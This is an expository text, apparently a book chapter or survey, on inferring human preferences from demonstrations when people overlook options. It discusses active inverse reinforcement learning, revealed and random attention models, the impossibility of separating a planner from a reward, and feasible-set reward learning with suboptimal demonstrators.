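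### Asking for the missing demonstration

A demonstration can show preferences only among the options available in its setting, and people often don't attend to all of those options. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup.

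Their model gives each feature its own rationality coefficient, βᵢ, and a weight, θᵢ, for how much the teacher cares about it. Behaviour depends only on the product βᵢθᵢ, so if βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and compares that variation with the variation produced by simulated teachers who did or didn't attend to them. It then asks for new demonstrations that take the neglected features into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these requests improved the learned reward more than random requests did.

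Variation is less informative when the setting itself limits a feature. If the laptop is always out of the arm's reach, no demonstration on that table can show how close to the laptop is too close, so the learner needs demonstrations on a different table.

### Choosing where to watch

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses a setting in each round and observes the expert there. The settings come from a fixed list and differ in how the world responds to actions, but the expert's reward function is the same in all of them. The goal is to find a reward function that leads to good behaviour in every setting on the list, including the worst case.

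Some changes to the reward function don't affect the best behaviour in a given setting, so demonstrations there can't reveal them. A learner can't tell whether a walker likes tunnels by observing walks in a town without one, however many it observes. The method measures how strongly each possible change in the reward would affect the best behaviour in each setting. It first cycles through all the settings to get a rough estimate. Then it repeatedly picks the setting that should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

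After the first phase, the guaranteed worst-case loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. This rate doesn't depend on how many settings are on the list. In a setting that isn't on the list, there may be a further loss from parts of the reward that no listed setting could reveal, and more demonstrations don't reduce that loss.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a learner that actively chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100. In another test, the learner could train on ten quite different settings and then faced 1,000 new ones. Its worst-case loss was 0.13 with active choice, 0.20 with cycling and 0.24 with demonstrations from only one setting. Active choice made no difference when all the training settings gave the same information about the reward.

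The learner often chose mazes that had no solution. The simulated expert could not reach any goal, so it wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the remaining squares. A person in the same maze might search for an exit or give up, and a learner that expected random wandering could mistake either behavior for a preference for certain squares.

The guarantee also covers experts who are slightly wrong about the task. The paper assumes that one reward function, close to the true one, explains such an expert's behaviour in every setting. Under this assumption, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, up to a constant factor and the usual error from limited data. More demonstrations don't remove the loss caused by the expert's mistakes.

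The hurried walker doesn't meet that condition, because they take the tunnel in a town where it is signposted but not in a town where it is obscure. No single reward for tunnels explains both choices, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### When the stove is hot

The requirement that the reward stay the same everywhere can also fail in everyday situations. Someone who lets a robot arm pass right over a cold stove doesn't want it to do so when the stove is on. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue that turning the stove on changes how much the distance to it matters but leaves the person's preference for safety over speed unchanged.

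Their method adjusts each feature to its context before calculating the reward. When the stove is off, every distance from it gets the same value, and when it is on, being close gets a worse value. The robot learns these adjustments by showing people two situations and asking in which one it better respects a particular feature, such as keeping away from the stove. The method learns from these comparisons, not from demonstrations. With simulated users, it matched the accuracy of earlier methods with a tenth as many questions about overall preference. In a 12-person study, participants could teach it their own preferences.

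A demonstration in a kitchen with a cold stove is evidence about cold stoves only, provided the robot's description of the situation includes the stove's temperature. Otherwise, the robot cannot represent the difference between a cold stove and a hot one.

### The last apple

In the stove example, the context is a fact about the kitchen. In his 1993 article *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that the context can also be the set of options itself. A guest at dinner sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Her choice between an apple and nothing depends on whether there is a second apple, even though she would have eaten only one.

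The Boltzmann formula can't reproduce this with a fixed reward for eating an apple. If she takes a lone apple 10% of the time, the formula predicts that with two equally good apples she will take one only 18% of the time. Knowing exactly which options she considered doesn't help, because the learner can have both menus right and still get this prediction wrong. To describe her, the reward itself has to depend on the choice set:

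P(d | r, C) = exp(β r(d, C)) / Σ exp(β r(c, C)).

The options a person passes up now affect the numerator too, because taking an apple means something different when it is the last one. But if the reward can depend on the menu in any way, a learner can explain every choice by giving each menu its own reward function, and nothing it learns from one menu would apply to another.

The solution is to let the menu matter only through specific features, such as whether an act leaves nothing for the other guests. Constraint inference works for the polite guest if "takes the last one" is on its list of possible constraints. If the list contains only "takes an apple", the learner infers a ban on apples from the first dinner and has to drop it after the second. Active choice of settings also works if the reward includes this feature, because the guest's reward function is then the same at both dinners.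 An active learner should compare the two baskets. The adjusted features in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' method can also handle the apples if the robot's description of the situation includes how many are left.

Another of Sen's examples is harder to handle this way. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would decline if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes what the guest believes about the host, and a designer is unlikely to have included a feature for that belief.

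In these cases, the guest's choice depends on the options she knows about. If there are more apples in the kitchen but nobody has told her, she will leave the only one in the basket out of politeness. A learner that knows about the apples in the kitchen, and assumes that she does too, will rule out politeness and conclude that she doesn't want an apple.

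## A chooser observed on several menus: what can be recovered about preferences

A learner would make fewer mistakes about the dinner guest if it could tell from her behaviour whether she knew about the apples in the kitchen. Economists have studied when this is possible, mostly by asking what someone's choices from several menus reveal. A menu here is everything available on one occasion, whether or not the chooser notices it.

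Without further assumptions, the choices reveal nothing about the chooser's preferences. Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Random Attention Model* that you can explain any choice by supposing that the chooser noticed only the option she took, and so never compared it with another.

Limited attention can explain the data as well as the Boltzmann formula does. Suppose a shopper buys whichever packet catches her eye, and each packet's chance of doing so is proportional to how prominent it is on the shelf. Her purchases then follow Luce's rule exactly. A reward-learning model would fit them perfectly and assign the highest reward to the most prominent packets, even though she never compared the packets.

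### Taking an option away

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, escape this result by assuming something about how attention changes from one menu to the next. Let Γ(S) be the options that someone notices on menu S. They assume that

Γ(S) = Γ(S without z) whenever z is not in Γ(S).

Masatlioglu and colleagues call a pattern of attention an attention filter if removing an option the chooser hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. This is a natural assumption for someone who doesn't know an option exists, since she can't react to its disappearance. It also holds for some common shortcuts, such as looking only at the first page of search results, because removing a product from the second page leaves the first page as it was. Masatlioglu and colleagues also assume that she has one fixed ranking of the options and picks the highest-ranked option she notices.

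Suppose a chooser picks x from the menu {x, y, z}, but picks y from {x, y}. If she hadn't noticed z on the larger menu, removing it would have left her attention unchanged, and she would have picked x again. So she noticed z and still picked x, which means she prefers x to z.

The two choices don't show how she ranks x and y. She may prefer y but have overlooked it when z was there, or she may prefer x but have overlooked it once z was gone. A third menu, {x, z}, might settle the question. If she picks z from it, then removing y from the original menu also changed her choice, so by the same argument she prefers x to y. No further menu of these three options could show that she prefers y to x. That would require a menu with a fourth option, from which she picks y, but picks something else when x is removed.

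### Finding the option she missed

The method can sometimes identify an option that someone overlooked. Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example with four supermarket products, here called almonds, cashews, walnuts and peanuts. A shopper likes them in that order but only visits the first aisle. The shop puts two products in that aisle, following rules that depend on what is in stock.

| In stock | In the first aisle | She buys |
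|---|---|---|
| Almonds, cashews, walnuts, peanuts | Walnuts, peanuts | Walnuts |
| Almonds, cashews, walnuts | Cashews, walnuts | Cashews |
| Almonds, cashews | Almonds, cashews | Almonds |
| Cashews, peanuts | Peanuts | Peanuts |

An observer who sees only the stock and the purchases can work out part of her ranking. When the peanuts ran out, she switched from walnuts to cashews, so she must have noticed the peanuts and preferred walnuts to them. When the walnuts ran out too, she switched from cashews to almonds, so she prefers cashews to walnuts, and therefore to peanuts. Yet she once bought peanuts when cashews were also in stock, so she can't have noticed the cashews that time.

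A standard learner would reach the opposite conclusion about cashews and peanuts, because this shopper never buys cashews while peanuts are in stock.

### People whose choices are consistent

The method works on this shopper because her choices look inconsistent. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that if a person's choices all fit a single ranking of everything on the menu, the method reveals neither that person's preferences nor which unchosen options they noticed.

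The hurried walker is such a person. Compare them with a second walker who loves scenery and knows all three routes, and suppose neither makes mistakes. Both take the scenic path whenever it is open. When it is closed, both take the main road, the hurried walker because they haven't heard of the tunnel and the scenery lover because the tunnel has no view. They make the same choice on every menu with at least two routes, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from their choices on those menus.

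The assumption about attention can also be wrong. On a crowded shelf, removing a packet that a shopper never noticed might make the others easier to see. If she then spots y and buys it, the method wrongly implies that she had noticed the missing packet and liked it less than x. The method makes a different error with the polite dinner guest, who takes an apple when there are two but nothing when there is one. It implies that she prefers the first apple to the second. The theory can be tested by checking that the preferences revealed this way don't run in a circle, but this test would not detect either error.

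Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as eye-tracking, or making a stronger assumption. If the chooser always considers at least two options, her choices from pairs reveal her whole ranking. That assumption is much safer when someone has just asked her to compare two options.

### Attention that varies

People don't notice the same options every time. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore let attention be random and assume only that removing an option never makes it less likely that someone will consider exactly a given set of the others. If μ(T | S) is the probability of considering the set T on menu S, then for any option b outside T,

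μ(T | S) ≤ μ(T | S without b).

From this they prove that if someone picks a more often when b is on the menu than when it isn't, she prefers a to b. When she picks a from the full menu, she has either considered b or not. Removing b can't make the second case less frequent. So if she picks a less often once b is gone, she must sometimes have considered both and picked a.

The paper's example is an online customer who prefers c to a and a to b. The products she sees depend on her device and search engine. She picks a 50% of the time when all three products are available, but only 15% of the time when b is missing. Applying the method to these choices correctly shows that she prefers a to b, but shows nothing about how she ranks c. A more specific theory, logit attention, gives every possible consideration set a fixed weight. It fits the same choices perfectly, but implies that she prefers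 a to b and b to c, which puts her favourite product last. A theory of attention can therefore fit the data perfectly and still be wrong.

A demonstrator who follows the Boltzmann formula exactly never produces the pattern this method needs, however many menus the learner observes, because adding an option to a menu only lowers the probability of choosing the others.

Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, tested theories of attention in an online experiment. The 2,135 participants made 12,297 choices, covering every possible menu. They had to do a small mental task to understand the options, and the task had three levels of difficulty. Aguiar and colleagues could reject the theory that people consider everything and differ only in their preferences, because the same preferences couldn't explain the choices at all three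 levels. They couldn't reject a version of logit attention in which difficulty changed attention but not preferences. Using that version, they estimate that about 24% of people may have missed their best option at the hardest level, compared with 4% at the easiest.

The full-attention theory described people's choices well at the hardest level alone, so a researcher with data from only that level would have had no sign that so many people might be overlooking a better option. Adding an option made another one more popular only at the middle level, so the method of Cattaneo and colleagues could have recovered little about preferences at the other two.

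### Limits on preferences instead of estimates

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* assumes even less about attention. Its method requires only that everyone considers at least k options, and allows any pattern of attention beyond that. If there are n options, the one a person picks must be among their n − k + 1 favourites. With five options and k = 4, the choice is one of the person's top two. With k = 2, it could be any option except their least favourite, and with k = 1, it could be any of the five.

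This is usually too little to determine preferences exactly, but data on many people can rule out a lot of possibilities. The paper applies the method to households choosing the deductible on their car insurance, the part of a claim they would pay themselves. Economists had often found that such choices implied an implausibly strong dislike of risk. The paper finds that a mild dislike is enough to explain the data if households chose from limited sets of options, as more than three in four must have done. Some choices that seemed to show fear of risk may have been made because people never considered the other options or were never quoted them.

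The same reasoning reveals very little from a single demonstration. If the learner can assume just that the demonstrator considered at least two of the roughly one million routes through twenty junctions, it can infer only that the demonstrated route isn't the worst of the million.

### Dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward

All of these theories still assume that people pick the best option they notice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption as well. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains everything about how the person chooses, including their biases, their false beliefs and the options they overlook. If π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, then

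p(R) = π.

A learner that observes behaviour sees the policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. Their one-line proof takes p to be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given.

| What the walker wants | How the walker chooses |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Takes the best of all the routes |
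| Speed | Takes the best of the routes they have heard of |
| Nothing | Takes the path out of habit |
| To do exactly what they do | Takes whatever is most rewarding right now |
| To avoid scenery | Takes the worst route by their own aims |

More data doesn't help, because the result holds even when the learner knows the person's complete policy, including what they would do on every menu. Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, whatever the learner does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

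### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Most of the explanations in the table seem contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't eliminate them. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps.

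1. Any planner and reward function that explain a policy can be used to compute it, by applying one to the other. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than the policy. For "wants nothing, acts out of habit", the program needs only the policy and a reward of zero. For "wants to do exactly what they do", it needs the policy, a reward of 1 for following it, and a planner that takes the most rewarding action. These explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible.
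3. Every explanation has an opposite. If a planner p with reward R explains the behaviour, so does an anti-rational planner with reward −R. The program for the opposite is almost the same, with two minus signs added.
4. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

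The fourth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Their example is anchoring, in which thinking about an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A reasonable explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. But this mostly shows that the reasonable explanation is complex, and the argument holds only if it is more complex than the alternatives. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that produces it might combine real aims with real biases.

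Even if it did, the third step would remain. One could reply that the two minus signs still make an explanation less probable, because a standard simplicity rule halves its probability for every extra bit of program. Ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely. But whether R or −R is shorter may depend on details of the programming language, and nothing guarantees that the shorter one is right. A learner that mistakenly adopted −R would work against everything the person wanted.

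Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. The explanation that the chooser wants nothing and acts out of habit remains simple even if the measure also counts the program's running time. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each absurd explanation has one trivial part.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People infer each other's aims all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and call these normative assumptions. A learner also needs such assumptions and can't get them from observations alone.

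The attention filter, together with the rule that people pick the best option they notice, is an assumption of this kind. It excludes the anti-rational planner, as does the Boltzmann model if β must be positive. The impossibility result is therefore compatible with the successes in economics, but it means those successes depend on economists having described the chooser correctly.

Another idea is to examine how the chooser makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. The action is the same in both cases, but one reward is exactly the negative of the other. If you could read the program she was running, you could see whether she was using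 the cards or his behaviour. But you would need to know what the parts of the program refer to, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) investigated how few assumptions a learner needs. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, whatever its biases, and then searched for the reward functions that would make the network produce the observed behaviour.

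They began by assuming that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This isn't enough on its own, because someone who always minimises −R also plans consistently. So they tested two further assumptions separately. In one version, the learner was given the demonstrator's rewards on 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, much as Reddy and colleagues had used tasks with known goals. In the other, it was given no rewards, but they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they first trained a network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted it.

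The tasks were small grid mazes with twelve kinds of simulated demonstrators. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, some misjudged risks, and half of them also chose noisily. Shah and colleagues measured the true reward an agent would earn by planning for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| What the learner assumed | Average over all demonstrators |
|---|---|
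| The demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Planner learned, most rewards known | 90% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86% |
| Planner learned without that start | 3% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. With an optimal demonstrator, the learner without a near-optimal start predicted actions in new mazes more accurately than the learner with one, at 72% against 64%. Its planner and reward together described the behaviour well, but the reward was useless on its own.

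Learning the planner helped on average, but Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about the results because the network planned only approximately. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner achieved 98%, compared with about 87% for the network trained on known rewards. But the exact planner achieved only 9% when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, and it averaged 72% across all twelve kinds of demonstrator, well below both successful versions of the learned planner.

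The demonstrator most like the hurried walker was the short-sighted one, who goes to a nearby reward without realising that there is a bigger one further away. When this demonstrator made no random errors, learning the planner didn't help. The two successful versions achieved 81% and 83%, and assuming an optimal demonstrator also achieved 83%. Learning the planner did help when the short-sighted demonstrator also made random errors. These results come from simulations in which the learner saw what each demonstrator would do from every square of a maze, which is far more than one trajectory.

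### One demonstration is one choice from one menu

A demonstration normally provides none of the variation in menus that these methods rely on. In their basic theory, Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that the observer knows what someone would choose from every possible menu. The number of menus with at least two options grows from four when there are three options to 1,013 when there are ten. Aguiar and colleagues ran an experiment to cover all their menus, and they note that data from outside the laboratory usually lack this variation. Cattaneo and colleagues recommend their method for people observed repeatedly while their options change, such as shoppers in a store that keeps adjusting its range.

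A single demonstration is one choice from one menu. The learner can't see whether removing an option would have changed the choice, so it can always explain the demonstration by supposing the demonstrator considered nothing else. Repeating the demonstration in the same setting shows how often the demonstrator makes each choice, but not what happens when the menu changes. If a learner concludes from such data that the demonstrator rejected a particular alternative, that conclusion comes from the learner's assumptions about attention.

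Some settings change by themselves, as when roadworks close a street for a week. A closure might reveal something about a driver whose attention shifts with the available routes, but it wouldn't distinguish the hurried walker from a scenery lover, because they make the same choices on every menu. To tell them apart, someone would have to change what the walker knows. If the town put up a sign for the tunnel, the hurried walker would start using it, while the scenery lover would stay on the path.

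## Demonstrators who each know one shortcut

Even without a sign, some walkers in the town may know about the tunnel. People often know different parts of a place, so between them they may know every shortcut, although none of them takes the best route. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) studied whether a learner can infer what such people want.

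Their test world is a 20×20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals. An agent at a portal's entrance can jump to its exit elsewhere on the grid. Simulated demonstrators start from random squares and head for the goal. Each knows one portal and acts as if the other 19 didn't exist.

### Nineteen people walk past

If there are 20 demonstrators, one uses any given portal and the other 19 walk past it. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that all 20 share one reward function and know the same map, and it tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often. The 19 walk past the portal because they don't know about it, but the learner infers that they prefer walking.

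Suppose a town has 20 shortcuts, each worth one unit of reward to anyone in a hurry. Twenty hurried walkers pass all 20 entrances, and each walker knows a different shortcut. At each entrance, one walker takes the shortcut and 19 don't. With β = 1, the reward difference that best fits these choices is ln(1/19) = −2.94. The learner therefore estimates that taking a shortcut lowers a walker's reward by almost three units, when it actually raises it by one. Giving each walker a separate β wouldn't help, because the walkers are all equally good at getting across town.

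### Within ε of the best

Kim and colleagues drop the model of how people choose. Their learner assumes only that each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour by at most some amount ε, for whatever reason.

They describe behaviour by its occupancy d, which is how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. If r lists the reward for each combination, the behaviour earns r·d in total. Its shortfall is

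SubOpt(r, d) = max r·d′ − r·d,

where the maximum covers every behaviour d′ that the environment allows. The feasible reward set contains the reward functions that keep every demonstrator k within their own bound:

R = { r : SubOpt(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every k }.

The rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1. Otherwise the learner could meet any bound by making all the rewards tiny. Setting every ε to zero gives Ng and Russell's original condition that the demonstrated behaviour is optimal.

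The maximum still covers options the demonstrators never considered, but the learner now concludes only that none of those options is more than ε better than what the demonstrator did. If ε is large enough, this is true even of a shortcut the demonstrator didn't know.

The hurried walker on the scenic path earns 1, while the tunnel would earn 3, so the true shortfall is 2. If the learner uses a bound of 2, both Speed and Scenery remain possible. Suppose a second hurried walker, with a bound of 1, takes the tunnel. Under Scenery, the tunnel is 2 units worse than the path, which is more than that bound allows, so the learner can rule Scenery out no matter how many people take the path. By contrast, a Boltzmann learner that saw three people on the path and one in the tunnel would be 95% confident in Scenery.

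The idea builds on *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024), which was motivated by racing teams. A team can observe its test drivers and juniors as well as its professionals. Suppose the best driver takes action A where a slightly worse driver takes B. The best driver's choice shows that A is at least as good as B, and the other driver's choice shows that A is better by no more than the bound on how much worse that driver is. A weaker driver who always does the same as the best one adds no information. Poiani and colleagues still required one optimal demonstrator, a requirement that Kim and colleagues removed.

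### What another demonstrator adds

Every new demonstrator adds a condition, so the feasible set can only shrink or stay the same. If the bounds are correct, the set always contains the true reward function.

Kim and colleagues prove that the set definitely shrinks if

ε′ < α / |Z|,

where ε′ is the new demonstrator's bound, Z is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of the new demonstrator's time spent outside Z. The proof uses a reward function that pays the same amount for everything in Z and nothing elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, but the new one loses α / |Z|. If that loss is larger than ε′, the new demonstrator rules this reward function out.

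This condition is very strict. Since α can't be more than 1, the bound of 0.1 that Kim and colleagues used in the grid can't satisfy it once earlier demonstrators have visited ten different pairs. The set can still shrink when the condition fails. It shrinks exactly when at least one reward function still in the set gives the new demonstrator a shortfall greater than ε′.

Two further theorems concern how close the set gets to the truth. Kim and colleagues measure the error of a reward function by the shortfall it assigns to the truly optimal behaviour, d*. If some demonstrator, or some mixture of demonstrators, has occupancy d and bound ε, then every reward function in the set has an error of at most

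‖d − d*‖₁ + ε.

The first term sums the differences between the two occupancies, so the learner does well if someone is nearly optimal and has a small bound. That condition can't explain success with one-portal demonstrators, because even a mixture of them uses each portal far less often than the optimal policy does.

The other theorem doesn't need anyone to be close to optimal. Take any reward function w whose error is more than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reward function r′ that makes d* optimal, with two properties. Under r′, the demonstrator's shortfall must be within δ of their bound, without exceeding it. And changing from r′ to w must increase the advantage of d* over the demonstrator. Then

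SubOpt(w, dₖ) = SubOpt(w, d*) + (w − r′)·(d* − dₖ) + SubOpt(r′, dₖ).

The first term on the right is more than δ, the second is positive and the third is at least εₖ − δ. Their sum is more than εₖ, so demonstrator k rules out w. If the demonstrators rule out every such w in this way, no reward function in the set has an error above δ. A finite number of demonstrators is enough, but their bounds have to be tight, because a demonstrator with a very loose bound never comes close to reaching it.

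The 20-shortcut town doesn't meet this condition. Each walker misses 19 shortcuts, so their true bound is 19. Suppose the only unknown part of the reward is v, the value of a shortcut. If v is positive, each walker falls short by 19v, so v can be at most 1. If v is negative, each walker's only mistake is using the shortcut they know, so v can be as low as −19. The learner therefore keeps every value from −19 to 1, which avoids the false conclusion that shortcuts are bad but doesn't establish that they are good. Adding a walker who knows 19 shortcuts and has a bound of 1 would narrow the range to between −0.05 and 1.

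### Results in the grid

Kim and colleagues' grid is easier than this town in one respect, because its portals matter for reaching a goal that all the demonstrators share. A learner that discovers the goal can work out from its own map that the portals are useful.

The experiments used demonstrators who each knew one portal, and also a series in which the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. Each demonstrator provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and every bound was 0.1. The errors are averages over 20 random maps.

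| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

With a single demonstrator, the two series describe the same situation, so the difference of 0.03 to 0.04 between their average errors gives a rough idea of how much these averages vary by chance. With one-portal demonstrators, maximum-entropy IRL improved by 0.014, which is less than that difference, so the 19 extra demonstrators gave it no clear benefit. The feasible-set method's improvement is far too large to be noise.

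Maximum-entropy IRL does improve when the demonstrators' knowledge grows. By the end of that series, more than half of them know each of the first ten portals, so the most common behaviour at those entrances is also the best.

A reward function that gives everything the same reward has zero error under this measure, so it is always in the feasible set. The learner, like Ng and Russell's, therefore needs a rule for choosing a more useful one. Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that creates the largest gap between the average demonstrator and a poor baseline, such as an agent that moves at random. This rule avoids the useless answer, but the results then depend on both the bounds and the selection rule, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The results also don't include how much true reward an agent would earn by following the learned reward function.

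### When a few good demonstrators are outnumbered

Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum-entropy IRL can fail badly even when the data contain a nearly optimal demonstrator. Their example has two actions, one better than the other. One demonstrator takes the better action, say, 99% of the time and has a bound of 0.01. Several others always take the worse action and each have a bound of 1, the largest possible.

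The feasible-set learner can't make a large error, because the good demonstrator's bound prevents the worse action's reward from being more than about 0.01 higher than the better action's. Maximum-entropy IRL adds up the evidence from every demonstrator. If they all have a β of 1, three bad demonstrators are enough to make it assign all the reward to the worse action. Giving the bad demonstrators a lower β increases the number needed but doesn't remove the problem unless their β is zero.

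In a similar example, methods that learn from rankings of demonstrations can also keep a large error because some comparisons are missing. Each of the better demonstrators is ranked above the worst one, but the best are not compared with the mediocre ones. Adding those comparisons can correct the result.

### Five tools and a language model

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic questions. Each question takes a chain of one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators knows only one tool. When a step needs a different tool, the demonstrator writes "unknown" instead of the tool's name but still fills in the right numbers.

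Kim and colleagues tested whether the trained model scored the fully correct answer higher than one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, it did so 70.2% of the time on average, and the rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. With maximum-entropy IRL, it averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

This shows that the method can run on a language model, but it is weaker evidence about unconsidered options. A demonstrator who writes "unknown" shows where their knowledge is missing, whereas a walker who passes a tunnel looks like someone who doesn't want to use it. The feasible-set method also had a baseline that maximum-entropy IRL lacked, which was the correct answer with every tool name replaced by "unknown". Comparing the demonstrations with this baseline singles out exactly the steps that the demonstrators got right.

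### A portal that nobody knows

If no demonstrator knows a portal, the bounds still limit its value, because using it can't beat any demonstration by more than that demonstrator's ε. The learner remains uncertain about the portal's value within that limit.

Kim and colleagues offer an optional extra condition that reduces this uncertainty by imposing a penalty of at least δ on any state-action pair that no demonstrator visited. Any behaviour that spends a share m of its time on such pairs then has a shortfall of at least δm minus the smallest of the demonstrators' bounds. This helps exclude reward functions that favour strange behaviour that nobody demonstrated. But it brings back the assumption that people avoided an option because it was worse, so a designer who suspects that all the demonstrators missed something should leave the condition out.

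### Who supplies the bound?

All of these guarantees require every ε to be a true upper bound. If the learner assumes the hurried walker is within 1 unit of the best when the real shortfall is 2, it rules out Speed and keeps Scenery. The Boltzmann learner made the same mistake, but this learner is certain of its conclusion.

The learner can sometimes detect a false bound. If it also sees the walker who takes the tunnel, and gives both walkers a bound of 1, then neither Speed nor Scenery fits, so at least one bound must be wrong. If everybody takes the path, the learner can't detect the error this way. A bound that is too large is safer because it leaves the learner uncertain instead of wrong.

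A true bound is hard to find because it depends on what the learner is trying to discover. A designer has to know how much the walker would value the tunnel to know how much the walker loses by not knowing about it. A racing team could compare lap times, but only if it already knows that the drivers care mainly about speed.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When the bounds are unknown, they suggest starting with large values and gradually reducing them while checking the learner's performance on separate data. That check requires an independent measure of good performance, which tasks with known rewards could provide. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using behaviour on such tasks to train a direct mapping from behaviour to rewards. A designer could also use the tasks to measure how far each person falls short. But a bound from one place may be false in another,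 because a walker who does well in their home town may miss many more shortcuts in a new one.

### Which models of the demonstrator survive an error

The alternative to a bound is a model of how the demonstrator chooses, but such models also go wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Skalse and Abate therefore expect some error in any realistic model.

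Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate. They consider a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward function matching the observed behaviour under its model. They then ask whether that reward function must have the same optimal policies as the true one, or even rank all policies in the same order.

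| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The last row describes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, the model used in Kim and colleagues' maximum-entropy baseline.

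The Boltzmann model is a much weaker assumption than optimality, but its condition still fails when each demonstrator knows only one portal. At each entrance where the portal is the best choice, 19 out of 20 demonstrators do something else.

None of the three models is robust to errors about how the environment responds to actions. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal acts as if entering it would leave them where they are, so a learner that assumes they plan with the real map makes this kind of error. The feasible-set method avoids it because it requires only the learner's map to be correct, and the bound covers the effects of the demonstrator's false map.

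Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. Two reward functions can be equivalent on this grid and opposite on a dry one. For instance, one might give a reward of 1 for each of the three movements, and the other −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 when the grid is slippery. On a dry grid, where the agent always goes straight, the first gives 1 for moving right and the second gives −1. If the demonstrator believes the grid is slippery, no amount of their behaviour can show which of the two reward functions they have.

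In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct model of the environment does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had presumed in their 2023 paper that it would lead to one. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when two functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. An arbitrarily small error in the environment model or the discount rate can put the inferred reward function 0.5 or more from the true one, and 0.5 is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions.

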